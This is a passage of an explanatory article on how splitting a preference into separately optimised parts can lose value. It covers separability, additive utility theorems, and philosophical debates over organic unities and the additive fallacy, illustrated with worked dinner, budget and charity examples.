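# Mistaken factorisation of preference: how solving subproblems separately can lose value

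## What it means to split a preference into parts

Mistaken factorisation of preference is an error in decision-making. A person or organisation divides one large goal into smaller problems, solves each by its own measure of success, and combines the solutions, but achieves less than the same resources would have allowed. Each solution may be the best one for its own problem. The error is in dividing the goal without allowing for how the value of one part, or the resources it needs, depends on the other parts. Decision theorists, operations researchers, philosophers of value, and people who write objectives for automated planners and AI systems have all worked on this problem, though they seldom use the same terms for it.

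The *whole preference* is the chooser's ranking of complete outcomes, based on everything the chooser cares about. A complete outcome leaves nothing relevant open. If only the dish and wine matter that evening, "steak with red wine" may be a complete outcome, but "steak" is not, because it leaves the wine open. When the ranking is numerical, the function U assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A *decomposition* splits the decision into subproblems, and a *part score* is the measure someone uses to solve one subproblem without looking at the rest. The *assembled choice* is the combination of these separately chosen solutions. The *decomposition loss* is the value under U of the best feasible outcome minus the value under U of the assembled choice.

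For two parts, write a for an option in one part, b for an option in the other, and s₁(a) and s₂(b) for their part scores. One solver picks p, an option with the highest s₁. The other picks q, an option with the highest s₂. The assembled choice is the pair (p, q), and

loss = max U(a, b) − U(p, q),

where the maximum runs over all feasible pairs. A bare ranking is enough to tell whether there is a loss at all. The size of the loss means something only if the gaps between the numbers do.

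### The dinner example

Suppose two people arrange a dinner without talking to each other. One picks the dish and the other picks the wine. They share the same whole preference, with these values:

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 3 | 10 |
| Steak | 9 | 2 |

The person who picks the dish assumes that the wine will be red, compares 9 with 3, and chooses steak. The person who picks the wine assumes that the dish will be fish, compares 10 with 3, and chooses white. The result is steak with white wine, worth 2, the lowest of the four combinations. Fish with white would have been worth 10, so the loss is 8. Both people calculated correctly, but the 9 and the 10 they expected depended on assumptions about the other's choice that turned out to be false.

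The result depends on what each person assumed about the other, and there are four possible pairs of assumptions:

| Dish chooser assumes | Wine chooser assumes | Assembled choice | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Fish | Steak, white | 2 | 8 |
| Red | Steak | Steak, red | 9 | 1 |
| White | Fish | Fish, white | 10 | 0 |
| White | Steak | Fish, red | 3 | 7 |

One of the four yields no loss, even though the two choosers knew no more about each other than in the other three, so a good result is weak evidence that a split was sound. Parts can also fit each other without forming the best whole. With steak and red, both assumptions turn out true, and neither person could improve the dinner by changing only the dish or only the wine, yet the pair still falls 1 short of the best.

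### Separability and additive utility

A part is *separable* if the ranking of its options stays the same whatever the other parts are. Decision analysts also call this preferential independence. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, which introduces a way of drawing conditional preferences as a diagram, define it by a comparison of pairs. In the notation used here, the part containing a is separable from the part containing b if, for all options,

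(a, b) is at least as good as (a′, b) exactly when (a, b′) is at least as good as (a′, b′).

Weirich's *Separability* (2015) illustrates the idea with a diner who prefers ham to beef, with or without cheese, and prefers cheese to no cheese on either meat. Someone can therefore choose the meat without knowing about the cheese. The dinner above can't be split this way, because steak is better than fish with red wine but worse with white.

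Separability can also hold in only one direction. In an example by Boutilier and colleagues, a diner always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, but wants white wine with the fish soup and red with the vegetable soup. The soup is separable from the wine, but not vice versa. A host can reach the best outcome by choosing the soup without considering the wine and then choosing the wine to match, but would have to guess if choosing the wine first.

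*Additive utility* is a stronger condition. U is additive if it equals the sum of one score for each part:

U(a, b) = s₁(a) + s₂(b).

Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) prove in *Multiattribute Utility Theory* that additivity implies separability. When (a, b) is compared with (a′, b), the term s₂(b) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a comparison of s₁(a) with s₁(a′). The same comparison remains if b is replaced with any other b′. They describe this as a lack of synergy between the attributes.

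For a given U, separability does not imply additivity. Weirich describes baskets of apples and bananas in which another apple always adds value, but adds less when there are already many bananas. Apples are separable because the order of the apple options never changes. But no sum of an apple score and a banana score can reproduce the change in how much an apple adds. Weirich calls the weaker property, which preserves only the order, ordinal separability. He calls the stronger one, which also preserves the shape of the utility curve, metric separability. Theorems on additive utility give the conditions under which a separable ranking can be rewritten as a sum, and they support the argument that values can be divided and added.

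### The basic safe case

Solving the parts separately loses no value if two conditions hold. First, U depends on the options only through the part scores, and rises whenever either part score rises. Second, every combination of part solutions is feasible. The assembled choice is then a best outcome.

The proof is short. By the condition on U, there is a function F, rising in both places, such that U(a, b) = F(s₁(a), s₂(b)). Take any pair (a, b) whatever. Since p has the highest score in its part, s₁(a) ≤ s₁(p), and likewise s₂(b) ≤ s₂(q). Therefore

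U(a, b) = F(s₁(a), s₂(b)) ≤ F(s₁(p), s₂(b)) ≤ F(s₁(p), s₂(q)) = U(p, q).

No pair is better than (p, q), and (p, q) is feasible because every combination is. With more than two parts, the same argument works by replacing one option at a time.

Addition plays no part in this. Any rising F will do, multiplication of positive scores included. Nor does the proof need U to rise strictly; it is enough that U never falls when a part score rises. Boyd, in *Decomposition Methods*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, states the result in that weaker form, for costs that one wants to keep low, and gives the maximum of two costs as an instance. If two workshops make the two halves of a machine at the same time, the machine is ready when the slower one finishes. Speeding up the faster workshop gains nothing, but it does no harm either, and two workshops that each minimise their own time also minimise the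 total. (Boyd uses "separable" for a whole problem, with its constraints. In the sense defined above, separability concerns the ranking alone.)

U must rise with each part score. Weirich uses a case about wealth and security to show that it isn't enough for the scores to determine U. More wealth makes a person better off when security is high, but when security is low, a slight rise in wealth that attracts publicity also raises the chance of a kidnapping and leaves the person worse off. Even if the value of the pair is a definite function of how good the wealth is and how good the security is, a planner told to increase wealth would sometimes do damage.

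### Three causes of loss

*Preference interaction* occurs when the value of an option in one part depends on what the chooser takes in another. Weirich uses the example of gloves. Two children each fetch one glove from a box, each assuming the other will bring a left one, and they return with two right gloves. A right glove is better than a left one when paired with a left glove and worse when paired with a right one, so no single score s₁ exists such that U always rises with it. The proof therefore fails at the start, and its middle steps, which depend on s₁, do not follow.

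Interaction of this kind also rules out an additive U. Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz prove this in *GAI-Networks* for a menu much like the dinner above, with utilities of 6 for meat with red wine, 4 for fish with white, 2 for meat with white and 0 for fish with red. If U were additive, replacing fish with meat would change the total by the same amount under either wine. Anyone who prefers meat to fish with red wine would then also prefer it with white, which contradicts the wish to match the wine to the dish. In the dinner example, replacing fish with steak adds 6 under red wine and subtracts 8 under white.

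Some interactions are harmless, because the proof fails only if an interaction reverses a ranking. The worth of an apple depends on the bananas, but more apples are still better than fewer, and two shoppers who each maximise their own fruit will fill the best basket if there is room and money for everything.

A *shared constraint* is a limit, such as a budget or the space available, that makes some combinations of part solutions impossible. Suppose a couple has 1,000 euros for a holiday, and one of them books the flight while the other books the hotel. A direct flight costs 600 euros and is worth 8 to them, while a flight with a stop costs 300 and is worth 5. A room with a sea view costs 600 and is worth 9, while a room on a back street costs 300 and is worth 3. U is the sum of the two values. Each of them picks the option worth more, and the total comes to 1,200 euros, which is over their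 budget.

Every inequality in the proof still holds here, but the last remark, that (p, q) is feasible, does not, so 17 is an upper bound that no holiday the couple can afford will reach. The combined choice has no value until they change it to fit their budget, and the loss depends on how they change it. If they have already paid for the flight, they have 400 euros left, so they stay on the back street and the holiday is worth 11. If they paid for the hotel first, they take a flight with a stop and the holiday is worth 14, the best they can do. If both switch to the cheaper option, it is worth 8.

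The couple could not have chosen between the direct flight and the sea view from the two rankings alone, since each ranking only puts the expensive option above the cheap one. Boutilier and colleagues show more generally that, with two independent attributes, separate rankings identify the best and worst pairs but leave the two mixed pairs unordered, which matters when the best pair is impossible. The couple need to know that giving up the direct flight loses 3 units of value and giving up the sea view loses 6, on a common scale. So under a shared constraint, it matters how much better one option is than another, which the basic safe case could ignore, and the flattening value of apples among bananas then matters too.

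An *uncounted effect* is a consequence of solving one part that affects U but is included in no part's score, or only in another part's. Suppose two parents divide up a Saturday. One plans lunch and scores drinks by how much the children enjoy them, giving cola a 5 and juice a 4. The other plans the afternoon. Cola at lunch keeps everyone awake that night, which lowers U by 6 points, but neither score includes sleep. The lunch planner picks cola, which nets −1 where juice would have brought 4, so the loss is 5. The second kind of uncounted effect is a lunch so heavy that it spoils the swimming. The afternoon score includes the swimming, but the lunch planner never looks at that score. In the proof, U is now F(s₁(a), s₂(b), e(a)), where e is the effect that nobody scored. Moving from juice to cola raises s₁ but also changes e, so the first inequality no longer follows.

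In the cola case, the whole preference is perfectly separable. Juice is better than cola whatever the family does in the afternoon, so a correct score for lunch exists, but the parent was using a different one. Weirich gives an example of the same problem. Less pepper may taste better than more when pepper is tasted alone, while two dashes taste better than one on both a carrot salad and a beet salad. The ranking of pepper is the same on both salads, but it is the opposite of the ranking in isolation. Weirich therefore defines separability as agreement between the ranking of the part and the ranking of the whole, rather than just a constant ranking of the part. If a part is separable, a safe score for it exists, but the solver still has to use that score.

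Preference interaction and a shared constraint are easy to confuse because both make one part's best option depend on the other part. Interaction comes from what the chooser wants, while a constraint limits what is possible. With another 200 euros, the couple could have both expensive options, and their problem would disappear. But only a change of taste would make white wine go with their steak. Boyd (2010) makes the same distinction in slides on optimisation across several subsystems. He calls both objective terms and constraints "complicating" if they appear in more than one subsystem, but he lists them separately.

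### Why people split problems anyway

A decision with ten parts and ten options for each part has ten billion possible outcomes, but only one hundred options across all the parts. At one per second, looking at every outcome would take more than three centuries, while looking at every option would take less than two minutes. Each additional part multiplies the number of outcomes by its number of options, so Boutilier and colleagues conclude that asking a person for their whole preference directly is usually infeasible.

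*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses the example of a safe to show how much work can be saved by solving a problem in parts. In the version given in course notes on the paper, the safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A thief who has to find the whole combination at once faces 100¹⁰ possibilities and will on average try half of them, or 5 × 10¹⁹. If a defect lets the thief solve each dial separately, the average falls to fifty trials per dial, or five hundred in all. Solving the dials separately works only because the right setting of each dial does not depend on the others.

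A second difficulty is that people struggle to compare options that differ in many attributes at once. Abdellaoui and Gonzales point out that a buyer can easily compare two computers that differ only in brand, but finds it much harder when they differ in processor, disk, screen, memory and price. Their chapter also shows a drawback of judging one attribute at a time. The standard theory treats every combination of attribute values as a possible outcome, including cars that no manufacturer makes, and this assumption can be only partly relaxed.

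*Generalised additive utility* is a middle form between one undivided U and a sum of single scores. It adds up scores for small groups of parts, which may overlap, so it keeps the interactions inside each group. In *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, Gonzales and Perny (2005) write the utility of a meal as one score for starter and main course together, another for main course and wine, and a third for dessert alone. Ten parts with ten options each, linked in a chain of nine overlapping pairs, need nine tables of 100 entries, or 900 numbers. A sum of single scores would need 100 numbers, and an undivided U would need ten billion.

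But the groups must be large enough. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, a jacket and trousers can each be black or white, and a person wants a red shirt if they match and a white shirt if they differ. No sum of scores for pairs of garments can express this preference. In such a sum, the red shirt's advantage over the white one would be a number for the jacket's colour plus a number for the trousers' colour. Adding up this advantage for the two matching suits involves the same four numbers as adding it up for the two mismatched suits, so the two totals would be equal. Under the stated preference, however, the total must be positive for the matching suits and negative for the mismatched ones, so the group has to contain all three garments.

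People disagree about how often real goals resemble the ham and cheese and how often they resemble the dinner. One view is that if the parts are well chosen and the scores complete, the sum of the part scores represents the whole preference well enough to act on. The opposing view is that value depends on the whole, so the worth of a part is often not settled until the rest is in place. A third, more practical position is to divide the work but coordinate the parts. Separate solvers keep their subproblems, and someone passes between them the information about wants, limits and side effects that their own scores leave out.

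## The case that values can be divided and added

Someone who wants to divide a preference and add up the parts can start with a ranking of complete outcomes, without any numbers, and check it for certain reversals. If there are none, they can prove that some sum of part scores puts the outcomes in the same order. Gérard Debreu gave a general proof in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960; reprinted 1983), and W. M. Gorman weakened one of its conditions in 1968.

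### From a ranking to a sum

The proof concerns groups of parts as well as single parts. A group is separable if the ranking of its combined options stays the same whatever the remaining parts are. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* describes a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle when she has none. If she always prefers more of each good to less, each good is separable by itself, but the group of car and bicycle is not. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls the condition on single parts weak separability and the condition on all groups strong separability.

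The theorem has four conditions. At least three parts must matter to the chooser. The chooser must be able to compare any two outcomes, and the comparisons must not run in circles. The ranking must be continuous, meaning roughly that the options vary without gaps and that a small enough change never turns a clearly better outcome into a worse one. Finally, every group of parts must be separable. Then there are part scores such that

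U(a, b, c, …) = s₁(a) + s₂(b) + s₃(c) + …

ranks the outcomes as the chooser does. Separability is also necessary, so a ranking with even one non-separable group has no additive U at all. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, uses a version that is easier to check, because it needs only the groups that leave out a single part. With ten parts, that means ten groups instead of 1,022.

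The scores are also nearly unique. Bergstrom shows that any other additive scores for the same ranking come from multiplying all of the original scores by one positive number and adding a constant to each. We can therefore meaningfully say that giving up one option loses twice as much value as giving up another, a comparison the couple with the 1,000-euro holiday budget needed to make.

Even when total value can't be written as a full sum, a single separable group allows some delegation. In another of Bergstrom's examples, a shopper's clothes are separable from everything else she buys. She can work out the best way to spend any given clothes budget without thinking about her other purchases. She then only has to decide how much to spend on clothes.

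Some rankings pass the test even though their formula seems to contain an interaction. One example is U = 1 + x + y + xy, where x and y are amounts of two goods. Another unit of x adds more to U when there is more y. But the formula equals (1 + x)(1 + y), and its logarithm is ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), a sum that ranks every outcome in the same order. The interaction came from the choice of scale, which makes no difference when choosing between outcomes that involve no risk.

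### Why two parts need a further condition

With only two parts, the only groups to check for separability are the single parts, and their separability doesn't guarantee that the total value can be written as a sum of a value for each part. Suppose someone values x loaves of bread and y jars of jam at x + y + xy², a formula of Bergstrom's.

| | No jam | 1 jar | 2 jars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loaf | 1 | 3 | 7 |
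| 3 loaves | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| 8 loaves | 8 | 17 | 42 |

More bread is better with any amount of jam, and more jam is better with any amount of bread, so both parts are separable. One loaf with one jar is worth 3, the same as three loaves with no jam, so the first jar makes up for going from three loaves to one. Three loaves with two jars are worth 17, the same as eight loaves with one jar, so the second jar makes up for going from eight loaves to three. If the values came from a sum, the two jars together would have to make up for going from eight loaves to one. They don't, because one loaf with two jars is worth 7 and eight loaves with no jam are worth 8. Rescaling the values can't turn them into a sum, because it doesn't change which combinations are equal or which is higher.

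The condition that this person violates is *double cancellation*. For any three options in each part, if

If (a, b′) is at least as good as (a′, b), and (a′, b″) is at least as good as (a″, b′), then (a, b″) is at least as good as (a″, b).

Every additive U satisfies this condition. The first two lines become s₁(a) + s₂(b′) ≥ s₁(a′) + s₂(b) and s₁(a′) + s₂(b″) ≥ s₁(a″) + s₂(b′). Adding them and cancelling s₁(a′) and s₂(b′), which appear on both sides, gives the third line. Debreu proved that the condition is also sufficient when there are two parts with continuous options. He used a geometric theorem about when a plane can be stretched so that three families of curves become three families of parallel straight lines. Here the families are the lines of equal bread, the lines of equal jam and the curves of equal value.

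As with the apples and bananas, the violation does no harm if there is enough money for everything. It matters when a limit forces a choice between one loaf with two jars and eight loaves with no jars. Part scores that satisfy the two equalities give both options the same total, although the second is better.

A third part makes double cancellation unnecessary as a separate condition, because it can serve as a measuring rod. Let the third part be money, let every pair of parts be separable, and write ~ for "exactly as good as". Suppose (a, b′) ~ (a′, b) and (a′, b″) ~ (a″, b′), as with the bread and jam. Starting from an amount m, find the amount m* for which (a, m) ~ (a′, m*) whatever b is. (The proof assumes that money can make up the difference, so that m* exists.) Then

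(a′, b, m) ~ (a, b′, m) ~ (a′, b′, m*).

The two ends share a′, so (b, m) ~ (b′, m*) whatever the first part is. It follows that

(a, b″, m) ~ (a′, b″, m*) ~ (a″, b′, m*) ~ (a″, b, m).

The first step uses the choice of m*, the second uses (a′, b″) ~ (a″, b′), and the third uses the result just obtained. Both ends of the chain have the same m, so (a, b″) ~ (a″, b), as double cancellation requires. A person with the bread and jam values must therefore violate separability somewhere once money is included. Perhaps the amount they would pay for more bread depends on how much jam they have.

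The need to find a matching m* is a real limitation. Gonzales points out that the standard theorems require this kind of adjustment to be possible in every part, which rules out applications where some parts come in separate steps. Many ordinary choices do, such as a dish, a job or a city. *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2026) collects what is known about such cases. With up to four yes-or-no parts, separability of every group is still enough for a sum. With five it isn't, and the notes reproduce a counterexample from Bradley, Hodge and Kilgour (2005). In slightly different notation, someone can have or lack each of five items, A to E, and has these preferences:

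| Preferred | Over |
|---|---|
| B, C and E | A and D |
| A and E | B and C |
| C and D | B and E |
| B | C and E |

Each letter appears equally often on the left and on the right. If the scores were sums, the left-hand sets would therefore have the same total score as the right-hand sets, but each left-hand set must score higher than the set it is paired with. For finite sets of options, a sum exists only if no list of preferences, of any length, balances in this way.

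### Sums over chances and over people

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about gambles in the 1940s. Suppose a person ranks all gambles consistently and the ranking is continuous in the probabilities. Suppose also that the person's preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Then one can choose U so that the person ranks gambles by expected value, the sum of each outcome's U multiplied by its probability. Adding is plausible here because only one outcome will happen. A wine can spoil the fish served with it, but not a meal that would have been served only if a coin had landed the other way.

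The outcomes in this sum are complete, and the axioms don't restrict how U depends on their parts. The dinner values from the previous section satisfy all the axioms. A coin toss between fish with white wine and steak with red has an expected value of 9.5, while a toss between fish with red and steak with white has one of 2.5. Both tosses give an even chance of each dish and each wine, so an additive U would give them the same expected value. A diner who prefers the first toss is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard but has no additive U.

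Scores also can't be freely rescaled when they are used to rank gambles. Suppose someone ranks gambles by the expected value of U = (1 + x)(1 + y), where x and y are each 1 if the person gets that good and 0 otherwise. A coin toss between both goods and neither is worth 2.5, while a toss between the first good alone and the second alone is worth 2. Taking the logarithm of U turns the product into a sum and preserves the ranking of riskless outcomes, but it makes the two tosses equal. Additive scores fitted to riskless outcomes could therefore mislead anyone who used them to choose under risk.

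John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem justifies adding value across people. He assumes that each person's ranking of gambles and the social ranking all satisfy the same axioms. He adds the Pareto condition, under which two options are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them, and one is better if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Social value is then the sum of individual utilities, each measured in suitable units.

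Schwarz's textbook explains how these assumptions rule out a preference for equality. In a version with two people, the choice is between an even distribution, (10, 10), and a fair coin toss between (0, 20) and (20, 0). Each person expects 10 either way and is indifferent, so the Pareto condition implies that society is too. Society also values the toss at the average of its two results. If (0, 20) and (20, 0) are equally good, each must therefore be as good as (10, 10). Anyone who thinks the even distribution is better has to reject one of the assumptions, and Schwarz suggests that those who accept expected utility should give up the Pareto condition for gambles.

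Harsanyi takes each person's utility as given, and his proof doesn't address how health, friendship and money combine within one life. Replacing the people in the proof with goods doesn't help, because the Pareto condition would then make two gambles equally good whenever they are equally good for each part taken alone. The two coin tosses over dinner are a counterexample, since they give the same chances for the dish and for the wine but aren't equally good. For several goods in one life, the case for a sum rests on Debreu's theorem, and therefore on whether the goods are separable.

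### Are these the parts that people ultimately value?

Schwarz argues in *Is value additive?* (2022) that values are separable if one picks the right ones. A person may want some things, such as freedom from pain, for their own sake and not as a means to something else or a sign of it. Schwarz calls these the ultimate bearers of value. A complete outcome fixes how much there is of each, and he argues that the outcome's value is the sum of the values of these amounts. An amount's value need not be proportional to its size, so a second million can add less than the first.

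His textbook shows why the choice of parts matters. Someone compares a small central flat for £800 a month with a larger suburban one for £600. They score location, size and cost, and get totals of −2 for the central flat and 0 for the suburban one. Then they add "short commute" and "can get up later" to the central flat's advantages, with matching penalties for the suburban flat. The totals become 0 and −2, which reverses the ranking. The extra entries count location again, because the commute was one reason the location was good. A part score should measure only what an option contributes while everything else that matters stays fixed, not how glad someone would be to hear of it. Someone may be unhappy to learn that they will live in a flat of 200 square metres, because it suggests a high rent, even if the space itself is good.

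Schwarz uses the same idea against apparent interactions. He likes cycling and he likes music, but he doesn't like doing both at once. He explains this by a third thing he cares about, which is being able to focus on what he is doing. Kant allegedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person and not in a vicious one. Schwarz suggests that the further value here is that people get what they deserve. His textbook treats a taste for wine now and then in the same way. The value of wine tonight depends on whether there was wine last night, so the list should record whether each evening's wine follows another. In each case the interaction is evidence that the list was incomplete. If happiness and virtue really were all that mattered, he thinks, more happiness would always be an improvement. (Philosophers who believe in organic unities, wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts'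 values, reject this diagnosis.)

The method works on the dinner. Each meal starts at 3, gains 7 if the wine matches the dish, and loses 1 if the dish is steak. Fish with red is then worth 3, fish with white 10, steak with red 9 and steak with white 2, as in the table. So the diner slightly prefers fish, cares a lot about the match and doesn't care about the colour of the wine apart from the match.

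But this repair would work for any table with two dishes and two wines. It uses four numbers (the starting value and the scores for steak, white wine and a match, where white wine happens to score 0) to reproduce four values. Schwarz accepts the general point that additivity is compatible with any values. If nothing else works, he writes, one can treat the complete outcome as the only bearer of value. He regards additivity as a rule for thinking about value, not as a substantive hypothesis. A critic can then object that a thesis compatible with every U implies nothing about the parts that people actually optimise.

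In the repaired dinner, the person choosing the dish now picks fish. The person choosing the wine has no reason to prefer either colour, and nobody can choose the match, because the other two choices determine it. The loss is 0 if the wine is white and 7 if it is red. Redescribing the dinner has replaced a preference interaction with a shared constraint, since no host can serve "steak, white wine, a good match". U is additive over the new parts, but the basic safe case also requires every combination to be feasible.

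Redescription can also undermine the theorem that justifies adding the values of the parts. In a 2023 comment on Schwarz's post, a reader considers a part that combines a person's happiness with whether they deserve it. Suppose the happiness of the deserving always matters more than that of the undeserving. The part's possible values then have a gap between them. The standard proofs assume that some adjustment of the part can match any intermediate value, but none can match a value in the gap. Schwarz agrees that this assumption can fail. He thinks it may not be a serious constraint, because adding imaginary options might fill the gap, but he leaves the question open.

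The best reply to the critic is to defend additivity only for lists that are much shorter than the set of outcomes they describe. Ten dishes and ten wines make a hundred possible dinners. A list of ten dish scores, ten wine scores and one bonus for a match has only 21 numbers, which must reproduce all hundred values. If a match were worth 7 with fish and 2 with lamb, the list would be wrong. Schwarz claims that most values can be decomposed, since things are usually good because of some of their features. This amounts to claiming that such short lists exist, which could be false.

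A new item can also be justified if it explains preferences it was not introduced to explain. If the cyclist values focus, he should also dislike podcasts on the bike and mind music less on a stationary bike. If he objects only to music on a moving bike, "focus" is just another name for that combination.

This reply keeps additivity from being empty, but it supports solving parts separately only when the parts are separable and someone has dealt with any constraints they share. A company's departments and a household's budget headings may not be separable, since people usually draw them up for other reasons. Their managers can learn from Schwarz's argument to look for a missing item when two parts interact, but the argument doesn't show that the scores they already use are safe.

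### Buying good feeling and effective help separately

Splitting a goal can also correct a mistake. People who give to charity often look for one gift that will both do good and make them feel good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), advises against this. "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings that come from a good deed, and "utilons" are units of actual benefit. He argues that someone who seeks both in one act gets less of each. He finds that a small kindness is enough to produce the feeling. If he knocks on a door to tell someone about an open trunk, and the person thanks him, he feels that he has done his good deed for the day. He can then choose the most effective way to give without considering how it will make him feel.

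In an invented example, a person has 100 euros to give, and U is the sum of warmth and help. The best single gift for both purposes, to a local fundraiser, brings 6 units of warmth and 10 of help, for a total of 16. If the person instead spends 10 euros on a present for a friend, it brings 6 of warmth and 1 of help. The other 90 euros, given to the most effective charity the person can find, bring 45 of help and no warmth, so the two separate gifts total 52. Splitting does better here than the search the giver would otherwise have made, in which every gift had to serve both purposes. It can't beat the best feasible outcome, because the decomposition loss is never negative.

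The advice works only if the values of warmth and help add up, at least roughly. A person who enjoys giving only when the gift is effective can't get the feeling from a present to a friend. The specialised options must also be much better at their own purpose than the compromise is, which isn't true if one project is nearly the best at both. Finally, both purchases come out of the same 100 euros, so somebody has to divide the money first. Otherwise, a person who spent whatever brought the most warmth might have nothing left for the charity. This hardly matters in Yudkowsky's case, because telling someone about an open trunk takes almost no time or money.

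A small good deed may also have an effect that the arithmetic leaves out, because someone who feels they have done their good deed for the day may skip the donation. Yudkowsky hopes for the opposite, since he discusses small good deeds as a way to restore willpower, but he bases this on his own experience and warns that different things work for different people. The gain from specialised options follows from the arithmetic once the conditions hold, but each person would have to find out whether a small kindness makes them more or less generous.

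### What would count against the position

For a fixed list of parts, one reliable reversal of preference is enough to refute additivity. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, someone choosing a flat prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 square metres at the beach when both cost £500 a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. Size and location together are then not separable from rent, and no sum of scores for size, location and rent can represent both preferences. A tester should vary the parts that the two options share, such as the rent here, while keeping them equal within each comparison, and should ask more than once because people make mistakes.

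Passing this test is weaker evidence. Wakker constructs a case with three parts, each of which can take levels including −1, 0 and 1. A scientist keeps the third part at 0 and observes that a person finds (−1, 0) exactly as good as (0, −1), and (1, −1) exactly as good as (−1, 1). Under any sum, these two equalities make (1, 0) exactly as good as (0, 1), but the person prefers (1, 0). None of the scientist's observations violates consistency or separability, and no finite set of observations could violate continuity. Anyone who checked the theorem's conditions one at a time would therefore find no violation and might conclude that additive scores fit. To find the problem, they would need to write each observed preference as an inequality between sums and check whether any scores satisfy all the inequalities together. Psychologists have been testing conditions of this kind since at least 1959.

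The broader claim, that most values come from short lists of separable features, is harder to refute because a defender can answer each reversal by adding an item to the list. The number of items needed is therefore the main evidence. A researcher could fit a list to half of a person's choices and use it to predict the other half. If the predictions hold, the person's values probably do divide in roughly that way. If nearly every new combination requires a new item, the list is becoming a table of complete outcomes, and the defender no longer has a reason to divide the preference.

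## The case that value depends on the whole

A list of valued features might have to grow with every new combination because some combinations have a value of their own. G. E. Moore defended this view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to his principle of organic unities, we should not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts.

Moore's best-known example is a person admiring something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, or none. Awareness alone isn't worth much either, since people are aware of dull and ugly things all day. But awareness of a beautiful object has great value, far more than the sum of the two. In Moore's view, each part keeps whatever value it has in isolation, and the extra value belongs to the whole.

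*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) lists more familiar cases. Tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish. A team of mediocre footballers who coordinate well can beat a team of brilliant individualists. A knife and fork are very useful together, but either is of limited use alone.

People can choose a knife and a fork separately without losing value, as with the apples and bananas, because a better knife is better with any fork. But a cook who picks each ingredient for its own taste can end up with a bad meal, because the right choice of each ingredient depends on the others.

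### Can facts have additive values?

Brown considers a version of the Kantian view of happiness and virtue in which a vicious person's happiness makes things worse. He argues that this counterexample refutes only a careless definition of additivity.

He treats the parts of an outcome as facts about it. "Ann is virtuous" is part of "Ann is virtuous and happy", because the second implies the first. The obvious rule for adding the values of two facts is

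v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y).

But "X and X" is the same fact as X, so the rule implies that v(X) = 2v(X), and every fact has a value of 0. The rule fails because it counts shared content twice. "Ann is virtuous" and "Ann is happy" both imply "Ann is virtuous or happy", and the sum includes the value of that fact once for each of them. Brown's corrected rule is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(if X, then Y),

where "if X, then Y" means only that X is false or Y is true. This rule is compatible with the Kantian view, and it puts almost no restriction on the values of complete outcomes.

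The dinner from the first section shows how little it restricts them. The smallest facts in Brown's scheme each rule out one complete outcome, and these values reproduce the dinner table:

| Fact about the dinner | Value |
|---|---|
| It isn't fish with red | 5 |
| It isn't fish with white | −2 |
| It isn't steak with red | −1 |
| It isn't steak with white | 6 |

Each dinner has three of these facts true of it, and their values are added together. Fish with white wine gets 5 − 1 + 6 = 10, and steak with white wine gets 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The totals for the other two dinners are also correct.

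Two people who plan the dish and the wine separately can't use these values, since every fact in the table involves both. Brown accepts a similar limit, arguing that additivity matters only if some parts can exist on their own, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. If only complete outcomes can exist, only their values matter, and additivity barely constrains them. So his reply answers the Kantian counterexample, but it doesn't give someone planning one part separately a usable score for that part.

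### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that if a typical killing is worse than a typical case of letting die, some other factor must explain the difference.

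Kagan objected to this inference in *The additive fallacy* (1988), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) sets out his argument. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan argues that this depends on assuming that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If killing always adds the same amount of badness, a single pair of cases in which killing is no worse than letting die shows that the amount is zero. But if the amount depends on the other factors, the pair shows only that killing adds nothing in that setting.

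Kagan offers two reasons to doubt the assumption. First, someone can describe another pair of cases, also differing only in killing and letting die, in which killing seems far worse. Rachels's method would then prove both that killing is worse and that it isn't. Second, the factors might combine by multiplication or some other function instead of addition.

A simple invented rule shows how Rachels could be right that Smith and Jones act equally badly in the bath cases, but wrong that killing is in general no worse than letting die. Suppose the badness of an act is the greater of two scores, one for the motive and one for the method. Wanting to murder a child scores 10, killing scores 6 and letting die scores 2. Smith and Jones both score 10, because their motive scores higher than either method. If neither had a bad motive, killing would score 6 and letting die would score 2.

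Under this rule, killing is never better than letting die. By the basic safe case, someone could reduce the badness of the motive and of the method separately without any loss. Kagan's objection therefore shows that a comparison in one setting can miss a factor that matters in others, but not that separate planning fails. For example, a taster who has compared wines only with fish may miss a difference that matters when choosing one for steak.

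Philosophers still disagree about what conflicting pairs of cases show. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill observes that Rachels's cases suggest killing is no different from letting die, while Hill's own cases suggest killing is worse. He holds that at least one of these intuitions must be mistaken, so each side needs to explain why the other's cases are misleading. If Kagan is right, both intuitions may be correct about their own cases, and only the general conclusions conflict. The dispute then depends on whether killing has a fixed moral weight, which is an assumption of Rachels's method.

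### Splitting and summing

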